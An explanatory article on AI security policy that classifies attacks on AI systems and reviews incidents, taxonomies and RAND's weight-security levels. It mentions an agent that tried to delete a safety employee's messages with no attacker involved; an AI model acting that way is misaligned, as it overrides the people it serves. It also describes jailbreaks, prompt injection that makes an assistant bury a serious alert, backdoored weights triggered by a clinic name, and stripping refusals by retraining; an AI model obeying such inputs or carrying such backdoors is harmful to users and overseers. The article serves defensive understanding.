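# Infrastructure attacks, weight tampering and behavioral exploits in AI security policy

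## The parts of an AI system and how to sort attacks on them

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against people who want to steal them, corrupt them, shut them down or use them in ways their makers forbid. It grew out of two older fields: computer security, which deals with intruders who get into machines and networks, and adversarial machine learning, which deals with inputs and training data that make a model give wrong or forbidden answers. In policy debates, "AI security" now tends to cover both.

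Attacks on AI systems fall roughly into three groups. In an infrastructure attack, someone gets into or disables the computers a company uses to run its model or do its other work. In weight tampering, someone changes the model itself without the knowledge of those who rely on it. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. In a behavioral exploit, someone gets a model to break the rules of its developer or of the business offering it, often just by typing the right text. Weight theft, the copying of secret weights, leaves the original model unchanged and usually starts with an infrastructure attack. A defense against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Better training, for example, does not protect an unlocked database. A law or a budget for "AI security" can therefore easily fail to cover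 the kind of attack that prompted it.

### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a customer asks an online travel agency's chat assistant whether she can get a refund for a canceled flight. The agency rents the assistant's model from a developer, which keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own servers.

Her message first goes through ordinary software. A program checks her account, stores the message in a database, attaches the secret key that identifies the agency to the developer, and assembles the text the model will read. That text opens with the system prompt, the agency's standing instructions, which might include its refund policy and a ban on discussing competitors. Earlier messages follow, then any documents the software has looked up, then her question. A filter may scan all this for forbidden requests. The servers, software, databases, keys and accounts together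 make up the serving stack.

The software first uses the weights at this point. It turns the text into numbers and passes them through one layer of weights after another to produce a likely next word or piece of a word. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The software reads the weights to answer her question but does not change them. Another filter may check the reply before she sees it.

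If the assistant can also act, the model writes a specially formatted line that names a tool, such as the agency's refund system. A program around the model then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls this program the agent wrapper and notes that it does this without notifying the user.

Refusals can come from either the model or the filters along this path. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the weights. The filters are separate programs, even when they use AI themselves. The model receives the agency's instructions, the documents and the customer's question as one stream of text. Markers separate the pieces, but as Rescorla explains, they do not reliably stop a model from treating a sentence in a document as an order.

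Now suppose the agency drops the developer's service and downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, run and modify. Customer conversations stay on the agency's machines, and the agency becomes responsible for protecting them. It also loses the original developer's filters and has none unless it installs its own. The downloaded model still refuses some requests because of its training, but further training can remove those refusals. Rescorla reports that this reduces the model's ability only slightly and that uncensored versions of popular open models are already easy to find. A developer that hosts its model can close an abusive customer's account or put a corrected model at the same web address overnight, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

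### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long used three words for what they protect. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. Integrity means that only people with permission can change it. Availability means that it works when they need it. Each can fail in the weights or in the serving stack:

| | Weights | Serving stack |
|---|---|---|
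| Confidentiality | An intruder copies a closed model's weights | A stranger reads customers' conversations |
| Integrity | Someone alters the weights, or corrupts the training data that shapes them | An intruder rewrites the system prompt or switches off a filter |
| Availability | Ransomware locks every copy of a model | A flood of requests takes the service down |

Confidentiality of the weights is not a concern for an open-weight model, because its owner publishes them. Their integrity matters even more, because thousands of people may be relying on copies.

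A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, has no obvious place in the table. The user reads no secret file and changes none, and the service keeps running. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals with this by adding a fourth attacker's goal for generative AI, called misuse. It also broadens "integrity" to cover attacks that make a system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, so a planted instruction on a web page can count even if every file is intact. It uses "privacy" where security engineers would say "confidentiality". Readers who see "integrity attack" in a policy paper therefore have to check whether the attack changed a file or only the system's output.

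### Four questions

A more practical way to sort an attack is to ask:

1. What access did the attacker need?
2. What did the attacker change or copy?
3. Does the fault persist in a clean copy of the model on clean servers?
4. Who can repair it?

Clean servers are freshly installed machines with sound settings and no intruder on them. A clean copy holds the weights as they were before any attacker influenced them. Imagining the servers replaced first, and then the weights, helps locate a fault. If the fault disappears with the old servers, it was in the serving stack. If it disappears only when the weights are replaced, that points to tampering. If it survives both replacements, it belongs to the model as its developer built it.

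If a tutoring company leaves its chatbot's database open to the internet without a password and a stranger copies 40,000 conversations, that is an infrastructure attack. The stranger needed only a network connection, never had to interact with the model, and left its weights untouched. Retraining the model would waste money, since the same model would leak nothing on properly configured servers. The company, or whoever manages its servers, has to close the database, replace any exposed keys and tell its users, although nobody can retrieve the conversations already copied.

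Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model to summarize referral letters, but gets an altered version that somebody uploaded under a name very close to the real one. This version has a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a trigger: it omits drug allergies whenever a letter mentions a particular clinic. The attacker changed the weights and needed a way to get the altered file to the hospital. Moving the model to more secure servers would not help, because the fault is in the weights. The hospital can fix the problem itself by replacing the file with the genuine release, and a cryptographic signature from the real publisher would have helped it notice the substitution. If the attacker had instead corrupted the developer's training data, the official release would have the fault too, and no clean copy would exist. The developer would have to find the bad data and train the model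 again.

In the last case, a paying customer of a hosted chatbot writes a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and the model answers it. The customer needs only an ordinary account, changes nothing in the system and copies nothing except the reply. The trick works even when the weights are genuine and the servers are uncompromised, though perhaps only in some attempts, because models do not always respond identically to the same input. The developer can train the model further, and the developer or the operator can add a filter. Rescorla describes the result as an arms race and doubts that jailbreaking will become hard any time soon. If the customer runs a downloaded copy of the model, only the customer can fix it.

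Real incidents are often harder to sort. An intruder might use a stolen password to enter a developer's network and then alter the weights. This is an infrastructure attack followed by weight tampering, and each step needs its own answers and its own repair. Sometimes an AI model breaks in, and the questions then apply to the systems it entered. The harm is a poor guide to the type of attack, because different attacks can cause the same harm. Private email can leak because a thief got into the mail server, or because an assistant authorized to read the mail obeyed an instruction hidden in one message. Changing passwords would help against the thief but would not stop the assistant from obeying hidden instructions.

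### How the published schemes divide the field

The leaked tutoring database would not appear in NIST's taxonomy, because Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity schemes. For the attacks they do cover, their work comes close to the question about access. They list four capabilities an attacker of generative AI may have: control of training data, the ability to send queries, "resource control" and "model control". "Resource control" means control of documents and web pages that the model will read, not servers.

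Model control covers both a person who plants a backdoor in a model for others to download and a person who trains the refusals out of a private copy. Both have the same access, but the user is the victim in the first case and, in the second, the attacker, who doesn't want the model repaired. Sorting attacks by access alone misses this difference, which is a reason to ask the other questions.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog from a US nonprofit research organization, divides an attacker's campaign into stages, called tactics. Its July 2026 version has 16 tactics, and 14 of them have a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of ordinary network intrusions. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practice on. Most of the tactics would therefore be familiar to any network defender, though this count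 doesn't measure how often attackers use them. The tutoring database fits in this catalog. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a presentation hosted by NIST, includes attacks on the computing workloads that host AI systems among its examples and notes that these workloads are not part of the model.

The catalog also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project with companies, expanded coverage of AI agents, and a switch to monthly releases. They consider traditional security models essential but incomplete, because these models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI opens.

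OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, has a Top 10 list for applications built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. According to *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025), the list concentrates on weaknesses in the application, such as prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads) and careless handling of the model's output. The list is useful to the travel agency's programmers because they can act on such weaknesses. Huwyler criticizes the list for neglecting other kinds of machine learning.

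*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be comprehensive. It lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, along with 25 types of harmful content. The framework includes both attacks and content because attackers combine them, for instance by using a jailbreak to obtain malicious code. The report's comparison of existing schemes calls for some caution, because it gives Cisco's own framework a "yes" in all seven rows and no other scheme more than one. ATLAS gets a "no" for covering systems of multiple agents and tools, but that rating predates the expansion Cunningham and Dotter describe.

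A list this long is valuable for finding gaps in a company's defenses but less helpful for deciding who should fix what. Harmful content, for example, is a result that can follow from a jailbreak, altered weights, or an intruder who switched off a filter, and it can also occur without any attack. The framework's definition of direct prompt injection also includes getting past safety constraints, which overlaps with its separate entry for jailbreaks.

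The choice of categories also affects the statistics. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents that reached the AI Incident Database, a public collection, between May 30 and November 17, 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 and the supply chain for 7. The misuse category includes deepfakes and disinformation as well as jailbreaks and prompt injection, and people can make deepfakes with tools that have no safeguards, so the 81 incidents can't all be counted as behavioral exploits. Huwyler also suspects that companies keep some internal failures to themselves. Because the figures cover only publicly known incidents, they can't be used to determine which attacks are most common.

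Penetration testers are hired to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, and they have traditionally counted an attack as successful when it gave them control of something, such as an account, a server or a database. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this standard misses an important kind of failure. In their example, an assistant sorts alerts for a company's security team, and an attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will later look up. The assistant obeys them, downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to a human analyst. It has failed at its job even though the attacker never took over a server or stole a password.

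They divide an AI system into three layers: computational resources, the behavior of learned models, and the operational objectives that behavior should serve, such as sorting alerts correctly. An attack succeeds when it makes the system behave in a way that violates an objective. Taking over a server is one way to do this, and they accept that in many systems it will be the most important. They count a model's mistake as a penetration only if the tester has defined the attacker's abilities, shown a feasible path, observed the behavior and identified the objective it violated. Since models vary from run to run, the tester's report should give a success rate or the conditions for reproducing the result.

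Those demands for evidence would improve many claims about hacked AI. But the division between resources and behavior is too coarse to guide remedies, as weight tampering shows. The scheme puts model files in the resource layer but lists poisoned training data among the ways to influence behavior without breaking in. The hospital's missing allergies could therefore fall into either category, depending on how the attacker got to the weights, even though someone has to replace the weights in both cases.

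### Two meanings of "AI security"

People who use the phrase may not be talking about the same job. For some it means protecting the laboratories that build the most capable models from spies, thieves and saboteurs. For others it means making models, and the products built on them, hard to manipulate. (A further use, AI as a tool for attacking or defending other computers, adds to the muddle.)

The argument for protecting laboratories is that what they hold is powerful. Nevo (2025), in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk with Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs, stressed that the attackers include states with vast resources, and that without security others could easily bypass a developer's safety measures. As the comparison between hosted and downloaded models shows, whoever steals a closed model's weights can use them much as if the developer had published them. The thief can run the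 model without filters and train the refusals away, which could undo years of work on safe behavior.

Harriet Farlow, who founded the Australian company Mileva Security Labs and used to work in the country's signals intelligence agency, writes in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026) that AI safety researchers and security professionals use the same term for different threats. The researchers mean highly capable and possibly uncontrollable systems, while the professionals mean ransomware, privacy breaches and fines at their own organizations. She argues that once governments see a technology mainly as a national security asset, the pursuit of strategic advantage displaces the effort to build trustworthy systems for everyone else. Her precedent is the dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when governments wanted special access to private communications and the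 weakness they proposed would have helped criminals just as much.

The objection has merit, because protecting a laboratory's network does not help the hospital with the altered model or the company whose assistant obeys strangers. It is harder to say whether one job is depriving the other of resources. Farlow draws on her experience of training and advising security staff, and offers no figures on how money or people are divided between the two. The jobs also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues point out that someone who knows a model's weights can design stronger attacks on its behavior. Preventing theft therefore gives the hosted model's users some protection, though not against attacks that need only an account.

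### Harm without an intruder

All of this assumes an attacker, and often there is none. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate hostile acts to security. It illustrates the distinction with a message garbled by random noise in transit. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient can detect the damage. A plain checksum is useless against a deliberate forger, who can compute a new one, so protection against accidents does not automatically work against attackers.

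The boundary is less clear with AI. Rescorla mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment, though nobody had attacked it. Some users who are refused a perfectly innocent request also try again, pleading that they will otherwise lose their job. They are using a jailbreaker's method with no bad purpose, and may not know that any rule is blocking them. In the agent's case, asking what access the attacker needed doesn't help because there was no attacker, and calling the event a security breach would send investigators looking for an intruder who does not exist. The remaining questions still apply. The fault may well persist on clean servers, and the developer, or whoever gave the agent permission to delete messages, can do something about it.

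The other gap is changes made by the vendor. A company that hosts a model can change the weights, the system prompt or the filters whenever it likes, and Rescorla notes that it could create special behavior for particular users. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was at one point tuned to praise Musk effusively. If a vendor changes the weights without telling customers, the change fits the description of weight tampering, but the vendor needs no unauthorized access to make it. The vendor also decides which copy counts as clean, and nobody else can restore the old one.

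Customers who run a downloaded model have some protection because the model does not change until they replace it. They can also test it, though Rescorla warns that they cannot detect malice by inspecting the weights and that a model might behave well in tests and badly in use. Apple and Meta run some of their hosted AI on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running, mainly to assure users that their data stays private. This proof does not establish that a secret model gives correct answers, and most commercial versions of the technology cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the machines, which a hosting company has.

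## Break-ins at the companies that run AI models

In a real case like the tutoring company's, the Chinese company DeepSeek left a much larger database unlocked. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that rivaled OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, then checked which of DeepSeek's machines a stranger could reach from the internet. They found about 30 addresses, most of which looked harmless, such as the chat page and the documentation for programmers. Within minutes, they also found a database that anyone could open without a password, Fortune (2025) reported.

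The database held more than a million log entries, the records that software writes as it runs, going back to January 6. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone could have read, altered or deleted them, but Wiz did not establish that anyone else had read the chats. Wiz thought that an intruder might also have got passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had set it up, but did not test this. DeepSeek promptly closed the database when Wiz reported it.

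The open database did not affect the model. R1's weights were already public, and a company running its own copy had no conversations in DeepSeek's logs. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* blurred this distinction by covering the database alongside tests of R1 itself. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks used basic jailbreaks to get phishing emails and malware from R1, and the company Enkrypt AI got harmful content in 45% of its attempts. Those results mattered to a company planning to run R1 on its own servers, but the database mattered more to someone about to type private information into DeepSeek's app.

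### Flaws in serving and scheduling software

An open database is usually one company's mistake, but a flaw in serving software can expose every company that uses the same program, including those that set their passwords carefully. The main serving program is the inference engine, which loads the weights into memory, takes in requests and computes the replies. Many hosting companies use the same few open-source engines.

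NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models, had a break-in of this kind in November 2026. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in the SGLang engine to run code on one server, and then reached other systems from there. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an old deployment. Logs also exposed two customers' keys. On November 8 the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in the service's confidential mode.

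Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed-off part of the hardware, so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. It does much less to protect against a bug in the program itself. The engine needs the customer's text in readable form to answer it, so an intruder who takes over the engine can read whatever the engine reads.

An intruder with this much control may also be able to copy or replace the weights, because the engine has to load them. NEAR AI's list of what was affected includes accounts, agents, requests and keys, but not weights.

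Scheduling software, such as Ray and Kubeflow, distributes computing jobs across many machines. It runs the code that its users submit, so a stranger who can reach it without a password may be able to run code without exploiting a flaw. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, intruders on unprotected AI servers can use expensive processors for free, copy or corrupt models and, in some workflow tools, run any code they like on the host machine. They can also get a company's keys from a configuration file left readable on the web.

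Ordinary security scanners often miss these openings. A scanner typically identifies a program, reads its version number and checks whether that version has a known flaw. Yang and colleagues explain that the standard databases of flaws have few entries for AI software, and that AI projects number their versions irregularly. Scanners built for websites also mainly check for other kinds of mistakes. The Tencent team's own scanner has more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI components. The fixes are familiar: updating the software, requiring a password, and keeping internal tools off the open internet.

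### Stolen keys

A key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. Anyone with a copy can use it, so a thief does not need to break in. A thief with a customer's key to a model service can get answers at the customer's expense, but this does not change the model. A stolen key belonging to the company that runs the service may give access to stored conversations or, in the worst case, the files that hold the weights.

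Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers of the hosting company Together AI that some prompts they had submitted in June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent caused the leak. While working on the company's public code, the agent included a key to a private collection of customer prompts. Together AI had collected these samples for software testing from requests to three models, mostly on four days. It kept them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that also had a break-in in July 2026. Somebody downloaded the samples with the key before Together AI withdrew it.

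The coding agent had made a mistake that human programmers also make; nobody had attacked it or the three models. Red Canary, a security company, recommends short-lived keys that give access only to what a task requires, and programs that scan code and logs for keys. It expects some keys to leak anyway, so it wants companies to be able to cancel them quickly. Canceling a key prevents further downloads but can't recover data already taken, so the amount of customer data a company keeps for testing also matters.

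### Prompts stolen from three hosting providers

A customer often does not know which company's machines will receive a prompt. Services such as OpenRouter take requests through a single connection and pass them on to many hosting companies, known as inference providers. A request may go through several companies, each of which can read all of it. Customers can ask for "zero data retention", which is supposed to mean that nobody routinely stores the prompt or the reply after processing.

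In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reported a large test of what happens to prompts along this route. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait known as canary tokens, in this case a unique web link and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. The team planted each secret in only one place, so if anyone used it, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

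Intruders broke into at least three providers, and none knew until the researchers told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest, the researchers sent a couple of hundred planted keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the thief took every request they sent in those periods. In some cases the thief was trying the keys within hours, searching the account for files and secrets and attempting to create new users to keep access. Secrets from two of the providers were used on the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

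Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting, which controls what a provider stores. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside, and this thief was copying traffic as it came in.

The test detects only thieves who try the planted keys, not those who only read prompts for business secrets, so three is a minimum. Dragos did not observe the theft of real customers' prompts, but considers it almost certain because the providers handled the planted prompts alongside genuine ones.

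Prompts also leaked without any break-in. Dragos found a marketplace that sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and some resellers were recording the traffic. One, apparently an individual on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Another reseller added about 1,000 hidden tokens, or word pieces, to every prompt, which changes the model's input and can change its answers without altering the weights.

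Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a privacy setting. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports a separate notice from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. It said it had since turned this off on the routes it had confirmed, and had found no sign that prompts had reached third parties. Automatic scanning could account for many visits to a link, but it is a poor explanation for another episode that The Hacker News describes. Somebody posted a planted link in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in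 Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the connection points through which providers offer particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of leaks. Neither company had named the providers by the start of December, so the three that were removed may not be the three that intruders had entered. OpenRouter said the research showed no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting Dragos's method for regular checks and tracing whether providers forward requests to others.

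These measures fit the problem because they test the companies that handle the prompts rather than the models. Regular testing matters most because customers would otherwise find it hard to check a promise of zero retention. Customers can also plant their own canary tokens and keep passwords out of prompts. Running a model on their own machines would remove the chain of providers, but Dragos thinks that for most teams this makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

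### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Even a company that hosts its own models relies on other firms' software to run its business. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had entered the internal systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report that Cathedral showed the *Washington Post*. According to the report, the agents used weaknesses in third-party business software and took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

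Cathedral described this as a warning to every American company, arguing that if weaknesses in ordinary office software can compromise an organization as advanced as Anthropic, they can compromise others too. An unnamed senior official told reporters that Chinese hackers might exploit similar flaws.

Anthropic confirmed the access but said it was limited to parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for customers and partners and some basic account records. It said that the researchers had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that they had earlier tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had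 no evidence of anyone else using the flaws.

The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it did, and of exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

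Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells cyber defense, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, who read the report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he described connected third-party applications as a huge problem for everyone.

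Cathedral showed that an intruder could get from a supplier's product to staff messages, which is good evidence about the security of Anthropic's suppliers. The incident is weak evidence about the security of the weights, because it did not show a route to them from those messages, and the failed direct attempts suggest that the company's own software was harder to enter. Still, a more patient intruder could use salaries and Slack messages to choose an employee to deceive or bribe, and chats about unreleased models may be worth stealing in themselves.

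### Insiders

An insider already has access that an outsider would have to gain. What an insider can take depends on the job. A support worker may be able to read conversations, while an engineer with the right account may be able to copy or alter the weights. The authorities accuse a former OpenAI engineer of a much simpler act, hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. Yildirim writes that the engineer was allegedly in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that the FBI is exploring whether the aim was to pass information to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

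A microphone can pick up conversations about how a company trains its models and what it plans to build, but it cannot capture the weights themselves. Encrypting the weights would not have protected those conversations. To guard against people already allowed in the building, a company has to limit what each of them can access, require a colleague's approval for the most sensitive actions, and watch for unusual behavior.

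### Why refusal training does not help

None of the intruders in these incidents had to get past a model's refusal. In the thefts that Dragos detected, some of the stolen requests never reached a model because the provider had already rejected them.

Yang and colleagues make the same point about testing. A scanner checks a server for known flaws by identifying the program it runs and the version, and the result is usually yes or no. A jailbreak test sends a model many disguised requests and measures how often it complies, so its result is a rate. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other. For example, a model could refuse every forbidden request while its server accepted commands from anyone on the internet. Customers therefore can't judge from jailbreak results alone whether their conversations are safe from intruders.

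Cathedral used AI agents to break in, so refusal training in an attacker's model might indirectly make such break-ins harder. This protects the victim only if the attacker uses a model that refuses, and the victim can't control which model the attacker uses.

### The theft of weights

Stolen chats can ruin people's privacy, but the theft of a powerful model's weights is potentially worse because of what the thief can do with them. RAND (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND, explains why the weights deserve special protection. Sella Nevo, whose talk on AI security came up earlier, co-wrote it, and the team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

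A model's weights are the product of everything that goes into training it, including data, research and computing power. Someone who steals them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs machines to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then use the model as freely as if the developer had published it.

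The loss is also permanent, because a company can replace a stolen key but cannot disable a thief's copy of a model. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because they are easier to guard than other secrets. An architecture is so small that an engineer can carry it out of the building in his head, and many researchers need to know it. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Few people need to read all of them, because most work only requires sending the model an input and getting its output. A company can therefore let staff and customers use the weights through an interface that never hands them over. (A rival can still train an imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation, without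 taking any weights.)

### RAND's attack categories and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. Several categories match the incidents above. The intruder at NEAR AI ran unauthorized code, the key in Together AI's public code was a compromised credential, and Cathedral came in through the supply chain. Another category, human intelligence, covers bribery, blackmail and planting a spy among the staff. The remaining five are undermining the access control system, bypassing the main defenses, attacks specific to AI, physical intrusion, and unusual routes to data or networks, such as reaching machines that have no internet connection.

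The study then asks which attackers could carry out each attack. It defines five classes of attacker by skill, time and money, and for each class a security level that should stop it:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
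| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organizations and their equals | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each of RAND's levels describes a result, and RAND lists measures that it thinks would achieve it. A company cannot reach level 3 by buying one product, because an attacker will use whichever route is still open. The levels cover only the secrecy of the weights, not tampering, outages or the misuse of legitimate accounts, so a developer could in principle reach level 4 and still leave customers' chats in an open database.

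RAND found in 2024 that the leading developers had not fully implemented even the most urgent security measures, although most were feasible within about a year. These measures included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, setting up programs against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to imitate serious attackers. RAND judged that no model connected to the internet could reach security level 5 at the time, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

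Laboratories have since adopted parts of the scheme. In February 2025 Google DeepMind began recommending RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, from level 2 for substantial help with cyberattacks up to level 4 for a model able to automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protection for its weights, including requiring two people to approve certain access and limiting outgoing data. These measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most determined state operations. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security data centers.

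These were recommendations, plans and companies' accounts of their own defenses, not independent findings that a laboratory had reached a given level. The incidents of late 2026 do not show this either. Cathedral's agents failed to break into Anthropic's own software within several days, but an attacker of the fourth class would have a year and 100 people.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights take up so much space that a company can make them slow to steal by limiting outgoing data. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. An intruder with full use of a 10-gigabit-per-second link would need a little over 13 minutes to copy it all. With a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 20 days.

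This stops an intruder who has little time. In Cathedral's 12 hours, someone could remove at most 25 gigabytes, or 2.5% of the file, which is too little for a working model. It also gives the company's security staff time to notice, as Anthropic's monitoring did on the day it cut off access. But the delay helps only if someone is monitoring for intruders. Thieves copied prompts from hosting providers for months without the providers' knowledge, and in that time a thief could take the whole model several times over at the same rate.

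A thief can also shorten the 20 days by rounding each weight to half a byte, which would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes and the wait to 10 days but make the model somewhat worse. If the company has five outbound connections and limits each one separately, a thief using all five could take the original file in four days, so the limit has to cover their combined traffic. An administrator, or a hacker with an administrator's password, can raise a limit that exists only in software, which is a reason to restrict the connection physically, as RAND suggests. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a portable drive.

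The limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for the model's replies to customers. A 1,000-word reply takes up about 6 kilobytes, so 50 gigabytes a day is enough for roughly eight million replies. A popular service might send many more. If it raised its limit to a terabyte a day, a thief able to use the whole allowance could take the weights within a day. The company therefore has to separate the channel for replies from every other outgoing channel and check that only replies pass through it.

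Stolen conversations are small enough to fit under any such limit on outgoing data. A million log lines of one kilobyte each total 1 gigabyte, which a limit of 50 gigabytes a day would let out in about half an hour. A stolen key is a few dozen characters long. A company that caps outgoing data to protect its weights still needs passwords on its databases and an up-to-date inference engine to protect its users.

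Such a limit is pointless for a published model. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and leaves such models out of its study. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1, so a thief would gain nothing by spending 20 days copying it from the company's servers. A break-in could still expose the chats of DeepSeek's users.

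## Hostile code in model files and software packages

People who download a published model face a different risk, because the download may contain a program that runs on their machine and can steal passwords before they use the model. The weights may be harmless or missing. This is an infrastructure attack, even though the program is distributed as a model.

### How loading a model can run a program

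Pickle is a standard way of saving data in Python, the main programming language of AI. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and those instructions can include calling a function. Normally the function reassembles an array of numbers, but an attacker can name a different function, such as one that downloads and runs a program. The computer runs that function while loading the file, before anyone has typed a prompt.

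Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this problem. A safetensors file holds an index of each array's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. But running the model also requires code that arranges the numbers into layers. The user's AI library already has that code for well-known designs, but the publisher of a new design often supplies it as a script alongside the weights. A user who runs that script is trusting the publisher as much as when loading a pickle file.

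| Download | Contents | Can it run a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Instructions for rebuilding a model | Yes, on loading |
| Keras or TensorFlow model | Weights and a description of the layers, sometimes with custom code | Sometimes, on loading or in use |
| Safetensors file | Numbers and an index | Not by design |
| GGUF file | Numbers, settings and usually a chat template | The template is a small program, which the software should confine to handling text |
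| Loader script | An ordinary program | Yes, when the user starts it |

Even if a file format isn't designed to run code, bugs in the software that reads the file can let it do so. In 2024 a researcher found that one popular program for running GGUF files did not confine their templates, so a hostile template could run any code on the machine. The developers fixed the flaw. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), an update from a company that scans models for security problems, describes a similar flaw in Keras, an AI library, which let a model's custom layers run code despite the library's protections.

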